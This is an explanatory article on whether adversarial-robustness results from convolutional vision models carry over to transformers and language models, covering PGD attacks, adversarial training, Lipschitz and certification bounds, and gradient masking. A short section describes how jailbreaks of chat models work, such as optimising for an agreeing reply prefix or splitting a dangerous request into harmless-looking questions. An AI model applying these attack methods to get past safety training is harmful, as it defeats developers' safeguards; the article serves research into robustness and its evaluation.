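# Transformers and adversarial robustness: do results from vision models hold for language models?

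## The question, the two architectures and the basic attack and defence

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses to make a machine-learning model fail. Research on adversarial examples developed through work on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. These were mostly convolutional networks (CNNs), neural networks that apply the same small filter at every position of their input. Today's most important AI models are transformers, neural networks built on an operation called attention, and many of them read and write text. Researchers have often not asked whether the older attacks, defences and findings hold for these newer models.

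Some work on language models starts from the hope that results from vision models carry over. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, adapted the standard image attack to text partly to draw on robustness research from other domains. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), however, had called it an open question in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* whether the insights of that research would apply to language models. In vision, even the "toy" problem of defending against tiny, bounded changes to pixels remains largely unsolved after a decade, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. If the vision results carry over, developers of language models can draw on many existing methods, but they should also expect most new defences to fail.

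Researchers continue to borrow from the vision literature. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, applies both its attacks and its training methods to language models that accept images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) returns to the original case of convolutional networks, twelve years after the first observation of adversarial examples.

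### The first adversarial examples

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture x that a classifier f labelled correctly, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l. They got AlexNet, a well-known CNN, to label a range of ordinary photographs as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and was hardly visible.

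The direction of a change to an image affects a classifier's accuracy far more than the size of the change. On images of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

The digit classifiers in the same paper were linear models and simple non-convolutional networks, so the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. The paper also found that an adversarial example made on one model often fooled another model with a different design or different training data, a property known as transferability.

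### Convolution and attention

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small neighbourhood of the input. On a sequence, with a filter three positions wide, the output at position i is

yᵢ = W₋₁xᵢ₋₁ + W₀xᵢ + W₁xᵢ₊₁

where each x is the vector of numbers at one position and the three matrices W hold weights that the network learned in training. The same three matrices serve at every position, and they stay the same whatever the input. On an image the neighbourhood is a small square, often 3 by 3 pixels.

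Attention computes its weights afresh from each input. A layer multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors for that position: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives a score, and the scores determine how much of each value goes into the output at i. For all positions together:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

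The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. Kᵀ is the transpose of K, so QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. The number of components in a query or key is d. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of its row, so the weights in each row are positive and sum to one. Each output is therefore a weighted average of the values at all positions.

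*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The transformer uses neither convolution nor recurrence, the older practice of reading a sequence one step at a time. It divides the dot products by √d because they otherwise grow with d and push the softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish. Gradients also matter to attackers, as explained below.

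Text enters such a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. The model represents each token with an embedding, a learned vector (of 512 numbers in their base model). It adds a second vector to encode the token's position, because attention by itself ignores order.

One attention layer connects any two positions directly, whereas a stack of ordinary convolutions with filters of width k needs on the order of n/k layers to connect the ends of a sequence of length n. If an attacker slightly alters the input to a convolutional layer, the weights stay fixed and the output changes in proportion, but in an attention layer the same alteration changes both the values and the weights that mix them.

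Still, the two architectures are more alike than they look. *Evolution* (2023) says they differ in how they share weights, since convolution uses the same set at every position and attention generates a set for each. *Evolution* and *Transformed CNNs* (2021) both restate a theorem by Cordonnier and colleagues that an attention layer with enough parallel attention operations, or "heads", can express any convolutional layer. Nine heads are enough for a 3 by 3 filter, with each head fixed on one of the nine pixels. On the language side, *Convolutions and Self-Attention* (2021) treats attention as a convolution whose weights vary with the input. It therefore seems that the architecture alone cannot make attention layers resist attacks that convolutional layers do not, and that any difference has to come from the weights that training produces.

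*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) brought transformers to images. Its vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches P pixels wide, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The model flattens each patch into a list of numbers, multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a patch embedding, and then processes the patches as a language model processes tokens.

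Every layer of a CNN has the importance of neighbouring pixels built in, while a ViT must learn most of it from data. When trained on ImageNet alone (1.3 million photographs), the ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than similarly sized ResNets, a standard family of CNNs. When trained on 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or beat the ResNets. Published ViTs and CNNs therefore often differ in training data as well as architecture, so a fair test of robustness needs a matched comparison, which keeps size, data and training procedure as equal as possible.

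Patches and tokens also differ in a way that matters to an attacker. A small change to a pixel moves the patch embedding by a small amount. But a token embedding comes from a table with one row per token, and no text corresponds to a vector between two rows.

### What the attacker may do

A threat model defines what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They advise defenders to assume a white-box attacker, who knows the whole system, including its weights. A defence that is secure against such an attacker is also secure against a black-box attacker, who can at most query the model, but the reverse does not hold.

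Image research usually limits the attacker with a budget ε in the ℓ∞ norm, which means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. Digital pictures store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, lets the attacker raise or lower each stored value by up to 4, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The attacker may change every value at once, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them.

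The budget is a proxy for the requirement that a change leave the picture's true label the same, which is harder to define. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede that real attackers rarely keep to such a limit. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones, and that a precise limit makes results comparable.

### The basic attack

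Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss of a model with weights θ on an input x with correct label y. The loss grows as the model assigns the correct label a lower probability, so the attacker wants to raise it. Near x the loss is roughly linear, so a change δ raises it by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If no component of δ may exceed ε in magnitude, the attacker maximises this sum by setting each δᵢ to ε times the sign of gᵢ. The increase is then about ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|, which can be large even when each term is very small, because there are 150,528 terms.

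This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, which dates from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats it in smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the altered input after t steps, α is the step size, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and sgn keeps only the sign of each component. Π projects the result onto the nearest point in the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each component to within ε of its original value. With ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255, a pixel that starts at 120 and whose gradient stays positive rises by 1 each step until it reaches 124, then stays there.

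In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse inputs than PGD does. Their reason was that when they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They tested two datasets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), so the results support the conjecture for such images but provide little evidence about other kinds of input.

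Image researchers now usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. They often measure it with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks: two variants of PGD, one optimisation-based attack and one that only queries the model. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) used both PGD and AutoAttack on ViTs in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, and neither attack needed a new formula.

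### The basic defence

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples that an attack generates against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a single problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the allowed change to each input that most increases the loss. The defender solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep the loss low even under those changes. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. With ten attack steps, each adjustment takes about eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

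A model with a small loss under every change in S would be safe against every allowed attack. PGD can find a harmful change but cannot prove that no worse one exists, so the protection is only as good as the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues reported accuracies of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks. These were records in 2017, but the CIFAR-10 model still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

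### From pixels and labels to tokens and forbidden outputs

The min-max formula applies to any network with usable gradients, convolutional or not, because the architecture enters only through the loss L. Applying it to a language model, however, requires first defining what counts as a small change, for the set S, and what counts as a correct answer, for L.

| | Image input | Text input |
|---|---|---|
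| **Convolution** | Classifiers such as AlexNet and ResNet, the source of most early robustness results | ByteNet and ConvS2S, translation models that preceded the transformer |
| **Attention** | Vision transformers | The 2017 transformer and today's language models |

Moving diagonally in this table, from a CNN on images to a transformer on text, changes both the architecture and the kind of input. If a robustness result disappears, this comparison cannot show which change was responsible. Cells in the same column differ only in architecture, and cells in the same row differ only in the kind of input.

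Shao and colleagues note that attacks on text replace words or characters, which is very different from the small, continuous changes used in computer vision. A gradient step on a token's embedding generally produces a vector that matches no token. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since inserting "not" can reverse a sentence.

The attacker's goal, which the table leaves out, usually changes as well. An attacker wants a classifier to give a wrong label, but the usual aim against a chat model is a jailbreak, an input that makes the model produce output its developers trained it to refuse. Rando and colleagues trace several difficulties to this shift. Image research has to limit how much the attacker can change a picture, because replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct label and so doesn't count as an attack. Bomb instructions are unwelcome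 whatever the prompt was, so a jailbreak needs no such limit and the attacker can write anything. No formal loss measures harm, so attackers optimise a substitute, such as the probability that the reply begins with a phrase of agreement. Deciding whether an attack succeeded also takes judgement. Researchers often leave this to another language model, which may count a harmless answer as a success because it is not a refusal.

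Some researchers conclude the opposite, that jailbreaks are the easier problem. They argue that a classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole and never label a cat that way, while a chat model only has to withhold certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it hard even to define what the model must withhold. They also acknowledge the view that researchers could have studied bounded problems in text, such as jailbreaks with a prefix of fixed length, but mostly preferred to study unrestricted attackers. If that view is right, part of the contrast between the two fields comes from the choice of problem and would remain even if the architectures were identical.

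### Four kinds of result

The results of a decade of vision research include attack methods, defence methods, quantitative findings and lessons about testing, and there is little reason to expect them all to transfer equally well to language models.

An attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) needs a gradient with respect to the input and a way to project the changed input back onto the allowed set. Transformers provide the gradient for both image patches and token embeddings. Projecting is trivial for pixels but hard for tokens, so the attack may partly carry over to language models.

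Defence methods require more than attacks do. Adversarial training needs an attack that uses little enough compute to run inside the training loop, and a set S that covers what attackers will later try. The defender has to cover all of S because an attacker needs only one success anywhere in it.

Quantitative findings depend most on the conditions of the experiment. The 46% figure comes from one dataset, one budget and one network, so there is no reason to expect the same figure for a language model. General patterns are more likely to carry over. For example, Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. Only new measurements can establish whether such a pattern holds for text.

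Of the lessons from vision research, those about testing depend least on the inputs being images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking, in which gradients mislead the attack and a vulnerable model looks robust. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concluded that testers must design attacks against the particular defence, because a claim of robustness is a claim that no allowed attack succeeds. That reasoning applies to any model, but it is harder to act on with text, where testers often lack a strong automatic attack to adapt. Rando and colleagues observed that human experts still found better jailbreaks than optimisation did.

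## What mathematics says about attention and convolution under small input changes

A mathematical bound on how much a small input change can alter a model's output holds however skilled the attacker is, whereas a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one succeeding. Such a bound is easy to state for convolution and much harder to obtain for attention.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which

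‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The double bars stand for length, here the usual Euclidean length unless stated otherwise. If K is 3, a change of length 0.1 to the input cannot move the output by more than 0.3. For a function with one input and one output, K is the steepest slope anywhere on its graph.

A classifier computes one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. An input change of length ε moves the list of scores by at most Kε, and the gap between two scores by at most √2·Kε, since one score can fall while the other rises. If the correct label leads all others by more than √2·Kε, no change of length ε can alter the answer. For ε = 36/255, a common budget in this literature, the required lead is about 2 when K = 10 and about 2 million when K = 10 million.

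Because its weights do not depend on the input, a convolutional layer amounts to multiplying by one matrix W and adding a constant. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector, written ‖W‖. The usual step between layers, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a constant of 1. The constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants. For a CNN with m layers, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, therefore give the bound

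Lip(f) ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₘ‖

This product is always finite, but it can be far above the true constant. If each of ten layers doubles the length of some vector, the bound is 1,024, even if no single input is stretched that much at every layer. Computing the true constant is NP-hard, and no known method does it efficiently for large networks.

### Why attention has no finite bound

Kim and colleagues proved that the dot-product attention of the standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A small case shows why. Take three tokens that are single numbers instead of vectors: t, a and −a. Set all weights to 1, so that each token serves as its own query, key and value. The scores for the first token are then t², ta and −ta, and the output at the first position is

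( t·e^(t²) + a·e^(ta) − a·e^(−ta) ) / ( e^(t²) + e^(ta) + e^(−ta) )

At t = 0 all the scores are zero, each token gets a weight of 1/3, and the output is the average of the three tokens, which is 0. For very small t the numerator is about t + 2a²t and the denominator is about 3. The slope of the output with respect to t is therefore

1/3 + (2/3)a²

The slope is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and about 6,667 for a = 100. Since a can be arbitrarily large, no single K covers every case. With a = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes the output from 0 to about 57.5. A convolution of width three with all weights equal to 1 adds the tokens, so its slope is 1 for every a.

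With N tokens, the slope at a zero token is 1/N plus the variance of the tokens, multiplied by a factor that depends on the weights. The zero token spreads its attention evenly, and a slight change to it shifts attention towards the tokens on one side. The further apart the other tokens lie, the more this shift changes the output. Kim and colleagues warn that this can also make training unstable when some inputs are near zero and others are large.

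L2 attention, a proposed replacement for dot-product attention, computes each score from the squared distance between query and key. If queries and keys share weights, it has a finite Lipschitz constant for every sequence length. Standard transformers still use the dot product, however, so any guarantee for them requires a limit on the inputs.

### Bounded inputs and long texts

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that transformers already contain such a limit. A normalisation layer typically subtracts the mean of each token vector's components, divides by their standard deviation and rescales the result with learned factors. The vectors that reach the attention layer therefore have length at most R, a radius that depends only on those factors. In the three-token example, capping a at 10 would limit the slope at t = 0 to 67.

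For n tokens within radius R, Castin and colleagues proved that

Lip(f) ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n )

Here V is the value matrix, and A combines the matrices for queries and keys. With everything else fixed, the bound grows like √n. They also showed that this rate is tight for realistic lengths. If V leaves vectors unchanged, some inputs reach a constant of at least √(n − 1)/2, as long as n is at most 1 + e^(2R²γ), where γ depends on A. In the language models BERT and GPT-2, R²γ is roughly 100 to 1,000, so the condition holds for any text a person could write.

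The √n arises because many tokens can attend to the same token. If all n tokens attend almost entirely to one token, moving that token by δ moves each of the n outputs by about δ, so the combined change has a length of about √n·δ.

Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the bound by 10, so the largest change it can prove harmless at one layer shrinks to a tenth. This affects text more than images, because an attacker can often choose the length of a prompt, while a standard ViT always receives the same number of patches. But the bound doesn't prove that long texts are easier to attack. If V leaves vectors unchanged, the local Lipschitz constant (the steepest slope at a given input) for a text that repeats a single token is 1 at every length.

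Castin and colleagues also measured local constants on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. In BERT, the constants grew roughly like n^(1/4), so a text had to be sixteen times longer to double the constant. In pretrained GPT-2, they could grow faster than √n, apparently because the size of the model's normalised token vectors varied with the length of the text. The team produced √n growth in BERT by feeding artificial vectors directly into the attention layers, but real text might never produce such vectors.

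The same √n rate holds for masked attention, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in models that generate text. A separate bound for extremely long inputs doesn't depend on n, but it contains the factor e^(2‖A‖R²), which exceeds e^200 for the models in the study, so the bound has no practical use.

Normalisation also magnifies small changes when the components of a vector are nearly equal, because it divides by their standard deviation. The magnification has no limit as the standard deviation approaches zero. Software usually adds a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the magnification finite, but it can still be very large. A finite bound for attention therefore doesn't guarantee a small bound for the whole transformer.

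### A claim that attention is smoother

Chen (2024), in *Is Smoothness the Key to Robustness?*, reached the opposite ranking and concluded that attention layers are inherently more robust than convolutional ones. The argument treats the inputs and outputs of a layer as probability distributions and measures the distance between two distributions by how far one would have to move probability to turn one into the other. It assumes random Gaussian weights, whose spread σ sets their typical size, and an unlimited number of tokens or channels. (A channel is the output of one filter.)

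Under these assumptions the bound for attention scales as σ⁶d^(5/2)M, where d is the length of a token vector and M is the number of attention heads. The bound for convolution scales as k√(σC), where C is the number of channels and the filter is 2k + 1 pixels wide. For σ = 0.05, d = 512, M = 8, k = 3 and C = 512, Chen gets about 0.74 for attention and 15 for convolution.

These numbers do not support the conclusion because the theorem for attention does not apply to the example. The theorem requires ‖A‖ to be at least 2/σ², which is 800 at these settings, but by the paper's own estimate, ‖A‖ is at most about 0.7 for random weights of this size.

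The scaling formulas also leave out constant factors, and including them reverses the result. When both full formulas are required to hold with a probability of at least 8/9, they give about 390 for attention and about 60 for convolution. These are only upper bounds, so the layer with the smaller bound can have the larger true Lipschitz constant. Chen acknowledges that lower bounds are missing. The extension to whole ViTs also counts only the learned scaling factor of each normalisation layer and ignores the division by the standard deviation.

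The experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs corrupted by noise, blur, snow and similar effects, not adversarial attacks. The small and base ViTs generally lost less accuracy than the ResNets. The large ViT was the smoothest of the three ViTs on Chen's measure, yet it lost 45 to 51 percentage points and did worse than every ResNet on four of the five corruptions. Two models built only from attention layers seemed almost unaffected, but as Chen also notes, they had little accuracy to lose, having classified only 34% and 12% of the clean images correctly.

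### Certified robustness for text

A certificate is a proof that no input change allowed by the threat model can alter a model's answer on a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, adapted a certification method from images to text. Their attacker may replace every word of a film review with one of up to eight similar words. The median review in the IMDB dataset has about 10³¹ possible variants, too many to check one by one.

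The method, interval bound propagation, covers all the variants at once. For each word, it finds the lowest and highest value of each embedding component among the allowed substitutes. These ranges define a box around the embeddings. It then computes the lowest and highest value that each neuron in the next layer could take. If a neuron computes 2x − y, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 3, its value lies between −1 and 4. The calculation continues layer by layer to the final scores. If the correct label has the highest score even in the worst case, the certificate covers every combination of substitutes.

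Jia and colleagues had to add rules for bounding the operations in attention. When two numbers each vary within an interval, the smallest and largest values of their product are among the four products of the intervals' end points. A softmax weight is largest when its own score is at its maximum and all other scores are at their minimum.

Intervals are often too wide because they ignore how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, the interval for x − x is −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their models to minimise the upper bound on the loss, which favours weights that keep the intervals tight. They tested the models with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters and recombines candidate reviews. For a CNN on IMDB, they found:

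| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly substituted examples added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| On the interval bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Training on the bound lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The resulting model's true robust accuracy lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, an unusually narrow range. The true robust accuracy of the model in the middle row could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

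Attention did not prevent certification in a shallow model. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a pre-transformer model with attention between the two sentences reached a certified accuracy of 72.4%, compared with 72.7% for a model that only summed word vectors. On IMDB, a recurrent network reached 63.0%, which was worse than the CNN. Jia and colleagues suggest that the bounds become looser over the recurrent network's long chain of computations, and a deep transformer faces a similar problem.

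The guarantee covers only the listed substitutions, not inserted words or paraphrases. It would not carry over directly to jailbreaks, because there is no limited set of jailbreak inputs to enclose in a box.

### Verifying transformers

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verification method for transformers. For each neuron, the method keeps two linear functions of the input, a lower bound and an upper bound on the neuron's value, instead of an interval. Linear functions preserve some of the dependence that intervals lose, so x − x correctly gives 0.

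Attention makes this difficult because it multiplies quantities that can both change, and because each output depends on every position. For a product xy, with x between lₓ and uₓ and y between l_y and u_y, Shi and colleagues used the bounds

l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·u_y

If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, x − y + 1 is an upper bound on their product. The bound is exact when both are 1, but when x = 1 and y = −1 it is 3, while the product is −1. An attention layer computes many products, and the slack in their bounds accumulates from layer to layer.

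The threat model of Shi and colleagues also differs from word substitution because it lets the embeddings of chosen words move anywhere within a distance ε (an embedding-space perturbation). A certificate covers every substitute whose embedding lies within ε of the original word's, along with many points that match no word, but it does not cover good synonyms that lie further away.

Later work has tightened the bounds. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) tried to find the exact size of the smallest harmful change instead of a lower bound on it. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) used closer approximations to the softmax, which verified more images from a set of 500 handwritten digits on three networks with attention layers.

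Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, added a second upper bound for products. In the example above, it is −x + y + 1, which gives exactly −1 at the point where the first bound gives 3. Taking the lower of the two bounds everywhere would be tighter, but the result is no longer linear, and the computation needed to pass it through the layers grows exponentially. They rewrote this minimum with ReLU functions, for which verifiers already have good linear bounds. On most of 1,400 tasks with ten sentiment classifiers, including the compact language model TinyBERT, this gave more precise results than the 2020 method but ran more slowly. They still describe the verification of transformers as "at a very early stage".

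In *CertViT*, Gupta and Verma (2023) tried to certify pretrained vision transformers through the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. They replaced dot-product attention with L2 attention, then alternated between shrinking the weights and restoring each layer's original outputs. They tested fourteen ImageNet models against perturbations of Euclidean length up to ε = 36/255. Certified accuracy was 21.7% for ViT-T/16 and 17.3% for DeiT-T, the two smallest models, with about 5 million parameters each. The other twelve, with 20 million to 278 million parameters, all scored 0%.

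The margin calculation shows why. Training reduced the bound for ViT-T/16 to 10.9, so the correct label needs a lead of about 2.2. The next larger model, ViT-S/16, still had a bound of 72.9, which requires a lead of nearly 15. Yet the model classified 51.3% of images correctly under PGD, so the zero arises because the bound is loose.

All these methods build their bounds layer by layer, and the models they have certified are far smaller than current chat models. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over the model's outputs on many noisy copies of an input. It does not need layer-by-layer bounds, so it avoids this particular limit on size. Its guarantee is statistical and applies to the voting system, not to a single run of the model.

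### Why worst-case bounds do not predict measured robustness

Gupta and Verma also report bounds and PGD results for models with ordinary training. On handwritten digits, their ViT with L2 attention had a bound of 1.4 × 10¹³ and their CNN a bound of 2,500, yet the ViT kept 63.4% accuracy under attack and the CNN only 45.9%. On CIFAR-10, the ViT again had a far larger bound (8.2 × 10¹⁶, compared with 27,000 for the CNN), but it kept only 33.7% accuracy while the CNN kept 51.1%. These accuracies are only upper limits on robust accuracy, but the size of the bound did not reliably indicate which model would do better.

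The ImageNet transformers showed the same mismatch before their weights were shrunk. The large ViT-L/16 had a bound more than ten billion times that of ViT-T/16, but it classified 70.2% of images correctly under attack, compared with 28.2% for ViT-T/16. Part of this difference comes from ViT-L/16's higher accuracy on clean images. Swin-L, a transformer that applies attention within small windows, had a bound about 14 times that of ViT-L/16 and classified 27.7% of images correctly under attack.

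Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can overstate how sensitive a network is, because the product assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which need not happen in a real network. The global constant also covers inputs that no photograph or text produces. Robustness depends on how far the correct label's score is above the next highest score, as well as on the constant. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 10 makes both the constant and that gap ten times larger, but changes none of the model's answers, with or without an attack.

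Training can affect robustness more than these mathematical properties do. The three CNNs from Jia and colleagues in the table above had the same basic architecture, but their certified accuracy ranged from 0.1% to 74.2%.

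## Gradient-based attacks on image transformers

Projected gradient descent (PGD) defeats normally trained vision transformers (ViTs) as thoroughly as it defeats CNNs. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk, 2021) tested four ViTs and four CNNs on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. PGD left the ViTs with at most 1.8% accuracy. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and is part of AutoAttack, reduced all eight models to 0%.

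An attack that reduces a model's accuracy to 0% has clearly worked. Adversarially trained models are harder to judge because PGD may miss harmful changes to the image. If attention makes gradients less informative, tests that rely on PGD will overstate the robustness of transformers and make comparisons with CNNs unfair.

### Gradient masking and its signs

Gradient masking is deliberate in some defences and a side effect of the network's design in others. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a typical pattern in which a masked model's loss, measured along the gradient direction, rises sharply near the image and then quickly falls. The slope at the image is therefore a poor guide to the loss further away.

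*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several signs of gradient masking. If a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, or a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, the gradients are probably misleading. Another sign is that an attack with an unlimited perturbation budget sometimes fails, even though it could replace the whole image. The other signs are that random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack found none, and that success does not rise as the budget grows.

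*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a model that passed these checks. Its accuracy was 76.31% after one PGD step and 43.65% after twenty, compared with 59.17% on adversarial examples made on a different model. Accuracy fell from 43.65% at a perturbation budget of 8/255 to 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and 0% at 64/255.

A defence can pass the checks even when its robustness figure is wrong. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences that passed even though standard attacks overestimated their robustness. One term in the attacks' loss dominated the others and pushed the attacks in a poor direction.

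### Softmax underflow in attention

A typical CNN classifier applies softmax once, at the output, while a transformer also applies it in every attention block. *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Jain and Dutta, 2024) argues that this makes ViTs inherently prone to gradient masking. It attributes the masking to underflow, in which a computer stores a very small number as zero.

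Software usually computes softmax by first subtracting the largest score from all the scores. If there are two keys and their scores differ by Δ, the smaller attention weight is

e^(−Δ) / (1 + e^(−Δ))

The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so e^(−Δ) becomes exactly zero once the score gap Δ exceeds about 104. With scores of 150 and 30, for example, the computed weights are exactly 1 and 0. The derivative of either weight with respect to either score is, apart from its sign, the product of the two weights, which is 1 × 0 = 0. The gradient therefore gives PGD no information about how to shift attention from one key to the other.

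Jain and Dutta measured the gap between the largest and second-largest scores in a normally trained ViT-B/16, which has twelve attention blocks. The gaps were in the tens in the first block and reached the hundreds in the last.

Their remedy, Adaptive Attention Scaling (AAS), multiplies the scores by a factor λ before the softmax. With λ = 0.01, a gap of 300 between two scores shrinks to 3, and the smaller weight rises from zero to about 5%. AAS finds a separate factor for each block by taking ten gradient steps on unaltered training images, towards the factors that most change the model's internal features. Each factor stays between 10⁻⁷ and 1. An ordinary attack then runs on the rescaled model.

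AAS was tested on an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. PGD-100 is projected gradient descent (PGD) run for 100 steps, and GAMA is a similar but stronger attack.

| Attack | Attention scores | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-100 | Unchanged | 61.10% | 30.01% |
| PGD-100 | Same factor in every block | 59.43% | 27.76% |
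| PGD-100 | Separate factors (AAS) | 58.01% | 27.02% |
| GAMA | Unchanged | 59.78% | 28.97% |
| GAMA | Separate factors (AAS) | 57.61% | 26.08% |

AAS lowered accuracy under PGD-100 by about three percentage points on both datasets. Ordinary PGD was still weaker after 1,000 steps. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the difference on CIFAR-10 grew to 7.55 points.

An error of three points could reverse a close comparison between a ViT and a CNN, but it is too small to make a defenceless model look robust. AutoAttack also corrects most of the error without any rescaling. On another adversarially trained ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 59.12% under PGD-100, 54.24% under PGD-100 with AAS and 53.14% under AutoAttack alone. The error therefore mainly affects studies that relied on PGD.

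### Underflow or saturation?

Rescaling changes the model as well as its gradients. Jain and Dutta fix the new factors before the attack begins and then measure the accuracy of the rescaled model. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images barely changed (87.43% before, 87.31% after), but the rescaled model could be less robust than the original. A cleaner test would run the original model on the adversarial images found using the rescaled one.

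Better evidence of masking comes from very large perturbation budgets. Under PGD with 20 steps, a ViT with ordinary adversarial training still classified some images correctly at 100/255. Under AAS, its accuracy fell to zero at about 60/255. Robustness at 100/255 is implausible, so PGD was probably missing adversarial examples.

Underflow may still not be the reason. At a gap of 104, the true derivative is about 10⁻⁴⁵, and replacing it with zero barely changes the total gradient, because gradients also flow through the values that attention averages. The derivative is already about two billionths at a gap of 20. A saturated softmax, which puts nearly all the weight on one key, therefore gives PGD almost no gradient through the attention weights, even in exact arithmetic. Rescaling relieves both saturation and underflow, so the experiment does not show which one is responsible. Repeating it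 in 64-bit arithmetic would help, because underflow there begins only at a gap of about 745.

The reported gaps also came from a normally trained ViT, while the accuracies in the table came from one with adversarial training, which may have smaller gaps. A factor of 0.0001 in every block shrinks even a gap of 1,000 to 0.1, so all keys get similar weights. Surprisingly, the model still classified 86.23% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its exact attention weights apparently mattered little on this dataset.

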